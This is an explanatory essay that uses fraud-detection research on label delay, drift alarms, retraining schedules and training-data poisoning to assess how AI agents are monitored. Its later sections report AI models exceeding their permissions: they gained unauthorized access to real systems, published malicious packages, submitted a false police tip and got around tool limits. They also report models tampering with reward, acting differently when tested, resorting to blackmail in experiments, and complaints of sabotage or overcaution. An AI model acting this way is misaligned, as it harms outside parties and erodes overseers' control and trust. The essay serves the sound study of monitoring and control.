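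*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) measured how long a working fraud system took to confirm that a card was compromised. The system blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day and most within a week to ten days, but cardholders reported some frauds weeks later. These delays cover only confirmed fraud, so they exclude fraud that nobody noticed.

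Much of the delay comes from a shortage of investigators. Meanwhile, more than 90% of the accounts had another transaction within a day of the first fraud. Nguyen and colleagues used these later transactions as evidence. A single purchase in a foreign country looks suspicious, but several more in the same country suggest the cardholder is on holiday. On a dataset of over 30 million transactions, a model that also used later purchases caught more fraud than one that used only earlier ones. The model can't stop the first payment, but it can help investigators decide which cards to check next.

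Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues explain in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* that investigators quickly label the few cases they check. Labels for the rest arrive later, when customers dispute payments. If enough time passes without a dispute, the company assumes that a payment was genuine.

Their method is to train one model on the investigators' feedback and another on the delayed labels, and then combine the two scores. Carcillo and colleagues use the same approach and write the combination as a weighted average:

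score = w × feedback model + (1 − w) × delayed-label model

A single model trained on all the labels would be simpler but slow to learn a new kind of fraud, because a few hundred recent answers from investigators would have little influence among millions of older payments. The two sets of labels also describe different populations because of the selective labels problem, so a model trained only on investigators' feedback would represent normal customers inaccurately.

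If a new scam begins on Monday and investigators confirm 15 cases by Tuesday night, the feedback model can start to detect it on Wednesday. The other model, which has a seven-day delay, gets no labeled examples of the scam until the following week. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) found in an early test that separate models worked better than the alternatives, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues later confirmed the benefit on more than 75 million online card payments made over three years.

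Malware researchers have tried a similar division of labor. The classifier in *FARM* (2026) adapts to a new family of malware from a handful of examples, then fully retrains once it has collected 100 examples. Full retraining raised its average F1 score from 0.85 after the quick adaptation to 0.94. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

### Alarms that watch only the inputs

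While it waits for labels, a company can compare this week's inputs with last month's and raise an alarm if they look very different. This can detect a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), but not a change in P(harmful given X) that leaves P(X) unchanged, because the comparison uses only the inputs.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, showed this on the card-payment dataset that Dasari examined. A simple fraud model was trained on the first 30 days. Monitors that used no labels then checked five later 30-day periods for changes in the inputs, the model's scores and its confidence.

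| What Solozobov altered | Periods in which the monitors detected it |
|---|---|
| Three of the inputs | 5 of 5 |
| Three of the inputs and some fraud labels | 5 of 5 |
| Fraud labels only | 0 of 5 |

In the last test, the share of payments labeled as fraud fell from 3.6% in the first period to 0.2% in the fifth, but the monitors' readings were the same as they would have been without the drop. This was certain in advance because the monitors' inputs hadn't changed. The other two tests were easy because the added noise was large. The experiment therefore illustrates that these monitors can miss a change in fraud, but it doesn't measure how often real fraud changes in ways they can't detect. A fraudster who changes tactics may well leave traces in the inputs, though one who closely imitates genuine customers will leave few.

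Some tools estimate a model's accuracy from its own confidence. Solozobov warns that these estimates tend to be too high after concept drift, because the model can remain confident in answers that have become wrong.

A more selective alarm counts how many cases fall close to the model's borderline between harmful and harmless, where a change is most likely to matter. Sethi and Kantardzic report that this produced fewer false alarms than reacting to any change in the inputs. They then designed a version for use against adversaries who study the monitor. It detected simulated attacks that conventional methods missed, and on average it needed labels for less than 6% of the data. But it can still only detect attacks that change something the system can read. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) prove in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that many common detectors miss some forms of drift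 entirely, and that combining different detectors can reduce how much drift goes undetected.

The dependable remedy is to get some labels sooner. Suppose staff thoroughly review 1,000 random unflagged cases each week and normally find about two harmful ones. If the rate of missed harm rises from 0.2% to 1%, they will find about ten, whether or not the input distribution P(X) has changed. A rise to 0.3% would add only about one case a week, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Random audits can therefore reveal a serious failure within a week, but staff need to combine many weeks of results to detect a slow decline.

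### Baselines that adjust themselves

An alarm also needs a baseline to compare today's activity with. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) examines how to choose one. A control chart, which comes from factory quality control, tracks a measurement and raises an alarm when the measurement is too many standard deviations from its average over a reference period. That period can be fixed, or it can be a moving window of recent activity.

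Five simulated AI agents answered 50 questions. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time, and the agents could learn the new answers by asking one another. The chart tracked changes in the group's answers as a whole.

Normal learning set off repeated false alarms when the baseline was fixed. A moving baseline, computed from the last 200 rounds, avoided most of them. It also detected when one agent suddenly began to give bad answers, but it mostly missed a gradual decline, which did lasting damage to the other agents' accuracy.

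A chart that compares each month with the month before will treat a 2% rise as normal, although 2% a month compounds to 27% in a year. Such a chart also has limited time to detect a sudden change. Helm and colleagues prove that once the whole reference window comes from after the change, the chance of an alarm returns to the usual false-alarm rate. Their proof assumes that readings are independent and stable when nothing is wrong, which they acknowledge wasn't true even in their own simulation. They also suspect, but haven't proved, that no monitor can ignore all legitimate learning and still catch every slow adversary.

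A defender can use both a moving baseline and a fixed one. The moving baseline could be used for daily alarms, while every few months a person compares current activity with the fixed one, an old period that staff have checked thoroughly. Most of the differences will have innocent explanations, which is tolerable in a quarterly review but would exhaust staff if an alarm raised them all day.

A model that retrains on whatever the company currently assumes is normal is also a self-adjusting baseline. Frequent retraining keeps the baseline current but gives slow, harmful change more chances to become part of it.

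### A simple retraining schedule

Suppose each retraining costs R, including computing, testing and staff time, and labels arrive L days late. The daily loss from missed harm grows by an amount a for each day that the model's training data is out of date. A company that retrains every T days spends an average of R/T per day on retraining.

Even a newly retrained model is L days out of date, because the most recent cases have no labels yet. Just before the next update it is L + T days out of date. On average it is L + T/2 days behind, which costs a(L + T/2) a day. The total is

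cost per day = R/T + aT/2 + aL

Retraining less often reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative with respect to T, −R/T² + a/2, to zero gives the best interval:

T* = √(2R/a)

If R is 20,000, a is 400 and L is 7, the best interval is √100, or 10 days. The table compares it with some alternatives.

| Retrain every | Label delay | Retraining | Loss between updates | Loss from label delay | Total per day |
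|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 7 days | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,800 | 6,800 |
| 5 days | 7 days | 4,000 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 7,800 |
| 20 days | 7 days | 1,000 | 4,000 | 2,800 | 7,800 |
| 10 days | 2 days | 2,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 4,800 |

Retraining twice as often as is optimal, or half as often, costs an extra 1,000 a day. That is about 15% of the total, so a rough estimate of the best interval is good enough. Because of the square root, the company's estimate of *a* can be off by a factor of four and the interval it chooses will still be within a factor of two of the best one.

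The label delay has no effect on the best retraining interval, but it is the largest single cost in the example. Cutting it from seven days to two saves 2,000 a day. The company would have to cut the cost of each retraining from 20,000 to 5,000 to save as much.

The delay matters even more when adversaries move faster. If *a* rises to 1,600, the best interval falls to 5 days and the total cost rises to 19,200 a day, of which 11,200 comes from late labels. Such a company should probably hire investigators before it buys more computing.

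To estimate *a*, the company can keep old versions of its model and test them on the latest labeled cases. If a version 30 days older would lose 12,000 more per day, *a* is about 12,000 / 30 = 400. This estimate can be too low because it counts only confirmed harm, and an AI developer with hardly any confirmed attacks would have little data to base it on.

The formula also makes several simplifying assumptions:

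- Losses grow in a straight line. An adversary who discovers a new method overnight causes a jump instead, and waiting for the next scheduled update could be expensive.
- All labels are correct and arrive after the same delay. In practice, investigators' feedback shortens the delay for some cases, and disputes that arrive late lengthen it for others.
- Each update takes effect at once and teaches the model everything that the available labels show. If training and testing take D days, the cost rises by another aD a day.
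- The adversary doesn't respond to the updates. If each new model leads to a new disguise within days, retraining is worth less than the formula suggests.

A slow update can also cause the next one to be skipped. In some of Dasari's simulations, a new model was due every 500 steps but took 520 steps to train and deploy. No update could begin while another was in progress, so the system skipped every second update.

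### Schedules, alarms and forecasts

A company can retrain on a fixed schedule, when an alarm suggests the model has become worse, or when a forecast suggests it soon will. A schedule is easy to plan around but wastes updates when nothing has changed. An alarm should in theory avoid that waste.

Dasari compared retraining on a schedule with retraining when an alarm went off, in 3,933 simulated runs on one artificial dataset and real data on network intrusions and loan defaults. Each policy could retrain 5, 10 or 20 times. One alarm went off when recent errors passed a threshold, and the other, ADWIN, when it found a statistically significant difference between earlier and later errors. The table shows accuracy on the artificial data after the data began to change, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

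| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Alternating patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule clearly did best under sudden and gradual change. The error threshold did best when two patterns alternated, but its lead was not statistically significant. The schedule also had the highest average accuracy on both real datasets, though each provided only three separate data streams.

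Noise often triggered the error-threshold alarm, which used 66% to 77% of its allowed retrainings before the real change occurred. The ADWIN alarm was not sensitive enough, particularly when the change was gradual. When the change was sudden, slower training raised the threshold policy's accuracy from 49.3% to 71.7%, because the policy couldn't use up its retrainings so quickly. Without a fixed limit on retraining, false alarms would have wasted money but left later updates available, and the schedule's advantage might have been smaller.

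On the card-fraud dataset, ADWIN used its whole allowance on false alarms in 51 of 54 preliminary trials. Fraud is so rare in this dataset that the error rate fluctuates even when nothing important has changed. Dasari then excluded the dataset from the main comparison because it contained no consistent decline for retraining to fix.

When the model also learned a little from every new case, the choice of retraining policy made almost no practical difference, and even never retraining did about as well. But this result assumed that the correct label arrived immediately after each prediction. *Training on the Future* (2026) shows that delays can matter a lot. It tested a forecasting method that updates itself from partly revealed outcomes. The method made 487 such updates on one dataset and 1,951 on another when there was no delay, but it made none on either when there was any delay.

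In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) tested a method that uses the records of earlier models to predict how the current model and possible replacements will perform. The method retrains if the predicted total cost of doing so, with an allowance for uncertainty, is lower than the cost of keeping the current model. They tested it on five real and two artificial datasets. The table shows results for predicting electricity prices at two retraining costs, equal to the cost of getting 90% or 10% of one period's predictions wrong.

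| Method | Retrainings when expensive | Total cost | Retrainings when cheap | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| ADWIN alarm | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Fixed interval | 1.0 | 3.34 | 1.0 | 2.54 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The forecast's advantage over an alarm is that it takes the cost of retraining into account. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) makes the related point that a detected change doesn't necessarily make retraining worthwhile, and trains its trigger to predict whether performance will decline.

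Forecasting had the lowest total cost on six of Regol and colleagues' seven datasets. The most relevant dataset here is the one on fake online reviews, whose writers have a reason to avoid detection. There, forecasting had a cost of 0.1293, compared with 0.1294 for the next best method and 0.1298 for ADWIN. Even perfect foresight would have reduced the cost only to 0.1275. Choosing the right day to retrain seems to have mattered very little on that dataset, though the result might differ for adversaries who watch for each update.

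A policy can also learn by trial and error when to retrain. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (Valli V and Ji, 2026) tested such a policy on a model that predicted late flights. The policy updated the model in 1.6% of periods, compared with 9.9% for a fixed schedule, and raised the F1 score from 0.172 to 0.207. Performance also held up when labels arrived late. But about 17.5% of flights were late, so predicting that every flight would be late would have given an F1 score of about 0.30. The comparison is poor evidence for any retraining policy because the model was so weak.

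Sadeghian and colleagues' system could retrain the model, return to the previous one or alert a person. They expected it to beat simpler policies on 13 data streams, but it didn't do so consistently. When retraining was cheap, policies that retrained frequently did best. When retraining was more expensive, the system beat retraining on a fixed schedule, retraining after an alarm and not responding at all on four streams, each within a limited range of costs.

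For most monitors, the evidence favors starting with a fixed retraining schedule. An extra update makes sense when investigators confirm a new type of attack, because a confirmed attack is better evidence than a statistical alarm. Dasari suggests testing schedules with extra updates triggered by drift, but doesn't test them.

### When retraining makes a monitor worse

The company treats undisputed payments as genuine, so fraud that nobody notices eventually enters the training data with the wrong label. The next model then learns to accept the cases that the last one missed. An adversary could encourage this deliberately.

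*Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) measured the damage by mixing known fraud into data that its detector treated as legitimate. On one dataset, detection of one type of disguised fraud fell from 80.5% with clean data to 68.2% when fraud made up 5% of the data, and to 39.0% at 10%. The false alarm rate also fell, from 4.6% to 2.7%, so anyone judging the detector by its false alarms would have thought it was improving.

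The detector still caught all the fraud of three other types on that dataset, and a second dataset showed no clear decline. Adding each available fraud case once, which made up 0.8% of the first dataset, also did no harm. A bank whose missed fraud is a tiny share of all payments is therefore fairly safe on average. The risk is greater within a small group of payments, such as those to one new merchant, where missed fraud could be a large share of the data the model learns from.

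A company can put each new model through a trial before relying on it, and keep the old one in case the new one fails. The best test cases come from random audits, because they weren't selected by the old model. But a trial delays good updates as well as bad ones. Sadeghian and colleagues found that removing the trial stage from their system improved results on 11 of 13 data streams when they counted a retraining as no worse than a single wrong prediction. They had designed one stream, with corrupted data, to show the value of going back to an old model, but their system did worse on it than policies that simply retrained. However, they counted every error equally, and the trial stage is worth more to a company that could suffer a disaster from one bad update.

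Retraining on recent cases alone can also make a model forget older attacks. In Dasari's loan data, a model that learned from every new case was 71.5% accurate without full retraining and 70.2% accurate with scheduled full retraining. Each full retraining used only a small batch of recent loans and discarded some of what the model had learned. The loss was small, but the borrowers weren't trying to exploit it, whereas fraudsters have a reason to bring back an old method once the monitor stops recognizing it.

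One remedy is to mix old cases with new ones. *ARGUS* (2026), a system for enforcing advertising rules, includes about 40% of its historical data when it learns a new policy, to avoid getting worse at enforcing old ones. For a fraud monitor, old attacks are probably more useful to keep than old ordinary payments, because the attacks are still examples of theft while the payments may reflect outdated shopping habits. Confirmed attacks are also rare enough that a company can keep them all and test every new model on them.

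### Retraining can't fill a gap in coverage

If some fraudulent payments look the same as genuine ones in every input a monitor reads, any model must give both the same score. If it flags 0.1% of those genuine payments, it will flag about 0.1% of the fraudulent ones. Retraining can lower the threshold, but then false alarms rise at the same rate as detection.

Sethi and Kantardzic explain that when attackers can imitate harmless cases this well, the defender has to collect new kinds of data. Banks, for example, had to collect data about recipients because retraining a login monitor could not make it detect that a customer had been tricked into paying. Sethi and Kantardzic also suggest accepting a model that is slightly easier to evade if this keeps attackers from learning enough to imitate harmless cases perfectly, because the defender can then still detect the attacks and recover.

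A channel that nobody monitors is a more extreme case, since it supplies no training examples. If half of all attacks go through it, even perfect retraining can't raise the share of attacks caught above 50%.

Displacement can also lead a company to retrain too often. In the schedule above, losses grew by 400 for each day without an update. Suppose 300 of this growth came from attackers moving to an unwatched channel, and only 100 from the model going out of date. The best interval is then √(2 × 20,000/100), or 20 days instead of 10. By retraining every 10 days, the company would waste 500 a day on a problem that retraining can't solve.

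To avoid this mistake, staff should sort the missed attacks they learn about by what the monitor could have read. If the monitor had no record of the attack, the company needs wider coverage. If the record looked just like harmless activity, the company needs a new source of evidence. Retraining is the right response only when the record differed from harmless activity in a way the old model hadn't learned.

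## How far fraud experience applies to AI agents

Staff can sort missed attacks by cause only if they eventually hear about them. Banks usually hear about missed fraud because customers notice missing money. Each case gives the bank a confirmed example to learn from. Most losses are also small enough to refund, and the average loss from unauthorised fraud in Britain was about £184 in 2025.

Serious sabotage by an AI agent would probably be rare and might be impossible to undo. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model's autonomous actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, an agent that weakened a safety test might do no visible harm until a developer relied on the result to release a dangerous model. Even then, investigators might never trace the harm back to the test.

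Lesser misbehavior by agents is more like fraud. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its AI model, Claude, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. In a more technical group of cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. They give its staff real examples to study, so fraud experience should be more useful here than against a single catastrophic act.

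### Ten small frauds and one decisive attack

Suppose a monitor catches 30% of attempts, and an adversary caught once can't try again. The chance of making ten attempts without being caught is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. A fraudster succeeds about 2.3 times on average before being caught. At £184 per success, the bank's loss is about £430, which it can afford. But if one success is enough to cause irreversible harm, the adversary has a 70% chance of causing it on the first attempt.

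| Chance of being caught per attempt | Still uncaught after ten attempts | Uncaught after one decisive attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 90% |
| 30% | 2.8% | 70% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 90% | Almost none | 10% |

To let through only 2.8% of decisive attacks, the monitor would need a detection rate of 97.2%.

The figures for ten attempts also assume that each attempt has an independent chance of being caught. Suppose instead that 30% of fraudsters use a method the monitor always catches and 70% use one it never catches. The monitor still catches 30% of first attempts, but 70% of the fraudsters remain uncaught after ten. A bank would learn about the missed fraud from customers' complaints, but an AI developer might not receive any.

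A decisive attack may take many steps, though, which gives the monitor more chances to catch it. If a plan needs ten steps and the monitor has an independent 30% chance of catching each, it catches 97.2% of such plans before they are complete. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during hacking tests, in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work each. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 failed to get a phone number, found another way to register an account, and published three versions of a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

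A single attack that does decisive harm can take several steps, giving the monitor several chances to detect it, as a series of small frauds would. The extra chances help only if the steps look suspicious and someone stops the run in time. Changing one number in a research report takes a single step, so the monitor has only one chance to detect it.

### When nobody confirms the harm

Confirmation can be slow even when an agent affects people outside the company. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October, almost 12 weeks later. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police had no reason to look for a false tip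 from an AI.

One of the four hacking incidents happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August. The company's first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

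The four incidents consisted of seven runs. If each run left one transcript, they account for about one transcript in 69 million. A random audit of a million transcripts would have had about a 1.4% chance of including any of them. In the earlier card data, where 0.2% of transactions were fraudulent, an audit of 1,000 transactions would find two frauds on average.

When harm is this rare, a developer has little choice but to search for particular warning signs, and such a search can find only harm that leaves those signs. An agent that falsified a safety result without going online could have passed the first scan, and nobody would have reviewed its transcript.

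### Test attacks in place of real ones

A fraud team can test its monitor on last month's confirmed fraud by real criminals. When an AI developer tests its monitor on synthetic attacks instead, the result depends on which attacks its staff choose to write.

Suppose a monitor catches 99% of crude attacks and 60% of careful ones. If 90% of the test attacks are crude, the measured detection rate is 95.1%. If 90% of real attacks are careful, the actual rate is 63.9%. The test overstates the actual rate because it used a different mix of attacks.

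Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, reports that UK AI Security Institute work from November 2026 found that measured miss rates depended heavily on how researchers produced the test attacks. A developer that publishes a detection rate should therefore explain where its test attacks came from and give separate rates for easy and difficult ones. GovAI's request that synthetic attacks resemble real ones is harder to meet, because nobody has a collection of real sabotage to compare them with.

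Real incidents make better tests, even if the agents in them were not trying to sabotage anything. Anthropic checked whether its current monitors would have caught three of its four hacking incidents. Its new live monitors catch such behavior reliably, and the misuse filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three. Filters designed to stop dangerous actions by autonomous agents would have blocked two. Monitors that review the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated.

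But three incidents are a tiny sample. A monitor that detects only 37% of incidents would still catch all three about 5% of the time. Anthropic also built some of these monitors after the incidents, when its staff already knew what to look for.

A developer can also train a model to misbehave and see what it does. Anthropic trained one on 80 environments, or practice tasks, in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the model attacked systems belonging to imaginary third parties and tampered with its own reward. None of the company's ordinary models went as far in the same simulations. A model like this can produce attacks that staff would not have thought of. But this model learned to misbehave in one way, and a model that misbehaves for another reason might attack differently.

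### What developers can do that banks can't

A bank sees a fraudster's logins and payments but not the planning. A developer can record nearly everything an agent does, including its written reasoning, which *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends monitoring for signs that the agent intends to misbehave. The developer can also put the agent back in the same situation and change one detail.

A bank cannot rerun a theft to find out what would have deterred the thief, but investigators can do this with an AI agent. In studying their hacking incidents, Anthropic's investigators restarted the models partway through and edited the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company, went ahead much less often when the investigators added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. A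 third model had originally stopped its attack on realizing that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the replays.

Developers can also restrict their agents far more severely than a bank can restrict its customers, who would soon leave if it stopped all payments for several weeks. After the incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also built a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI paused its riskiest evaluations after its own incident, and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October.

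Perhaps the biggest difference is that a developer can change the agent itself and use its help to find weaknesses, which a bank can rarely do with fraudsters. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of a model's training after seeing signs that it was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks. The company now asks outside testers to have a model look for weaknesses in a test environment, with the internet disconnected and people watching, before the real test begins.

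These powers help only if a company uses them. Anthropic says its hacking tests had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts. Automated monitors had also correctly flagged some faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

### Copies that fail alike

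Thousands of fraudsters have different skills and habits, so some will make mistakes that others avoid. A developer, by contrast, may run thousands of copies of one model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company.

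If a monitor has an independent 30% chance of flagging each of nine bad runs, it will flag at least one of them 96% of the time. But if the runs look innocent for the same reason, the monitor may flag all nine or none, in which case its chance of missing all nine is 70%, the same as its chance of missing a single run.

The similarity between copies also helps the defender. Once staff confirm one case, they can search the other copies' transcripts for the same behavior. They can also correct all the copies with one update, whereas arresting one card thief does not stop the next.

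The monitor may also resemble the agent. monika_j and Hobbhahn note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and want outside evaluators to check that the monitors can be trusted. Banks have corrupt employees, as TD Bank found, but their payment reviewers don't usually resemble the fraudsters so closely.

### Models that recognize tests

American air was cleaner on days when the official monitors were running. AI agents may likewise behave better when they think someone is testing them. Upstox reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned about whether it was in a test, and that Anthropic found this had a "moderate effect" on its behavior, generally toward following safety expectations. Anthropic did not think this had kept it from finding important problems in the model, partly because it also examined the model's internal activity and its behavior in real use.

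Even a moderate effect can distort a measurement. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5% of the sessions it takes for real work and in 1% of those it takes for tests. If it recognizes 80% of tests, the tests will show misbehavior in 1.8% of sessions (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5%). The developer would underestimate misbehavior by almost two thirds, and the error would grow as the agent got better at recognizing tests.

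Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake, repeatedly describing the real internet as a simulation while it was attacking real systems. Anthropic later built a simulated version of this kind of test, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30% of the time. In the simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might be more careful in the real world, or they might mistake it for a simulation as Mythos 5 did.

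Random audits of ordinary work partly avoid this problem because the agent has no staged scenario to recognize. They can show whether common kinds of misbehavior are as rare in ordinary work as in tests.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than Taylor and colleagues had expected. Earlier in 2026, Jordan Taylor gave his personal view that people could usually catch models that deliberately did bad things, but warned that we might be "playing on easy-mode" for now. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has already fallen behind what the models can do. Fraudsters also improve, but banks have never had to plan for all of them getting much better on the same day, as AI agents could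 when a new model is released.

### The dispute over intent

Fraudsters intend to steal. It is much less clear what the agents in the 2026 incidents were trying to do.

Many people who work on AI control treat a capable model as a potential insider threat, like an employee with access to sensitive systems and motives of his own. Anthropic's alignment researchers call it agentic misalignment when a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or influence an evaluation. In some of their case studies, agents altered records or hid a change to code. In earlier experiments, models resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage, though Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. Researchers designed these scenarios to bring out bad behavior, so the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary work.

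Others think the agents in the real incidents were working around obstacles to finish a task. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out." The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's October account of unintended actions supports this reading. Fortune reports that the company attributes most of those cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

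The evidence from the hacking incidents is mixed. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide what the models had done. But in July the company said Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

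Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the internet was real, and it sometimes noted that its next step would work whether or not it was. When investigators questioned it later, it was more likely to admit possible harm if they told it no outside observer would see the answer. This behavior is hard to explain as an honest mistake, but it doesn't amount to a secret plan. Anthropic describes the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness.

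Users have even less information to judge by. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, reports complaints that Claude was sabotaging users' machine-learning research. Anthropic attributed the behavior to excessive caution. Its spokesperson also said that the company had limited some of the newest model's AI research skills during training. Bad work could therefore result from sabotage, excessive caution, or limits the developer placed on the model's abilities. A monitor with access only to the finished work can't distinguish these causes.

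### What to monitor when the intent is unclear

The choice model assumes an adversary who compares channels and avoids the well-monitored ones. An agent that is only trying to finish its task will take any open route, monitored or not. Closing one route can still make it try another, so displacement can happen even when the agent isn't trying to escape detection. For this kind of agent, past incidents are a reasonable guide to what the monitor will face next. If an agent does hide from the monitor, the known incidents would mostly be the ones it failed to hide, and a month without incidents might only mean that it was waiting.

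Some defensive measures make sense on either reading, while others depend on which is right:

| Measure | If the agent is working around obstacles | If the agent is working against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor tests and training as well as ordinary work | Catches accidents wherever they happen | Leaves fewer unwatched channels |
| Check irreversible actions before they run | Stops a reckless shortcut | Can stop a decisive attack |
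| Keep logs that the agent can't edit | Shows what went wrong | Provides evidence it can't falsify |
| Remove impossible tasks | Removes a common reason to break rules | Helps little |
| Keep the timing of audits secret | Makes little difference | Makes it harder to wait for a gap |

The first three don't require knowing what the agent intends. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says effective monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorized actions and unsanctioned strategies. Someone who sees an agent deleting a customer's files should stop it first and investigate the reason later.

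The reason matters more when the developer decides how to prevent a repeat. Anthropic now advises testers to make sure a task is solvable and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". Clearer instructions may be enough for an agent that misunderstood its limits. They would do little about an agent that understood its limits and ignored them, and the developer might have to withdraw or retrain that model.

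A developer can also assume different intent for different kinds of work. For routine coding, where mistakes are usually reversible, the 2026 incidents are a reasonable guide to what monitors should look for. For work where one failure could be permanent, such as safety research or access to unreleased models, it is safer to plan for an agent that knows where the monitoring is weak, even though none of Anthropic's four hacking incidents involved such an agent.
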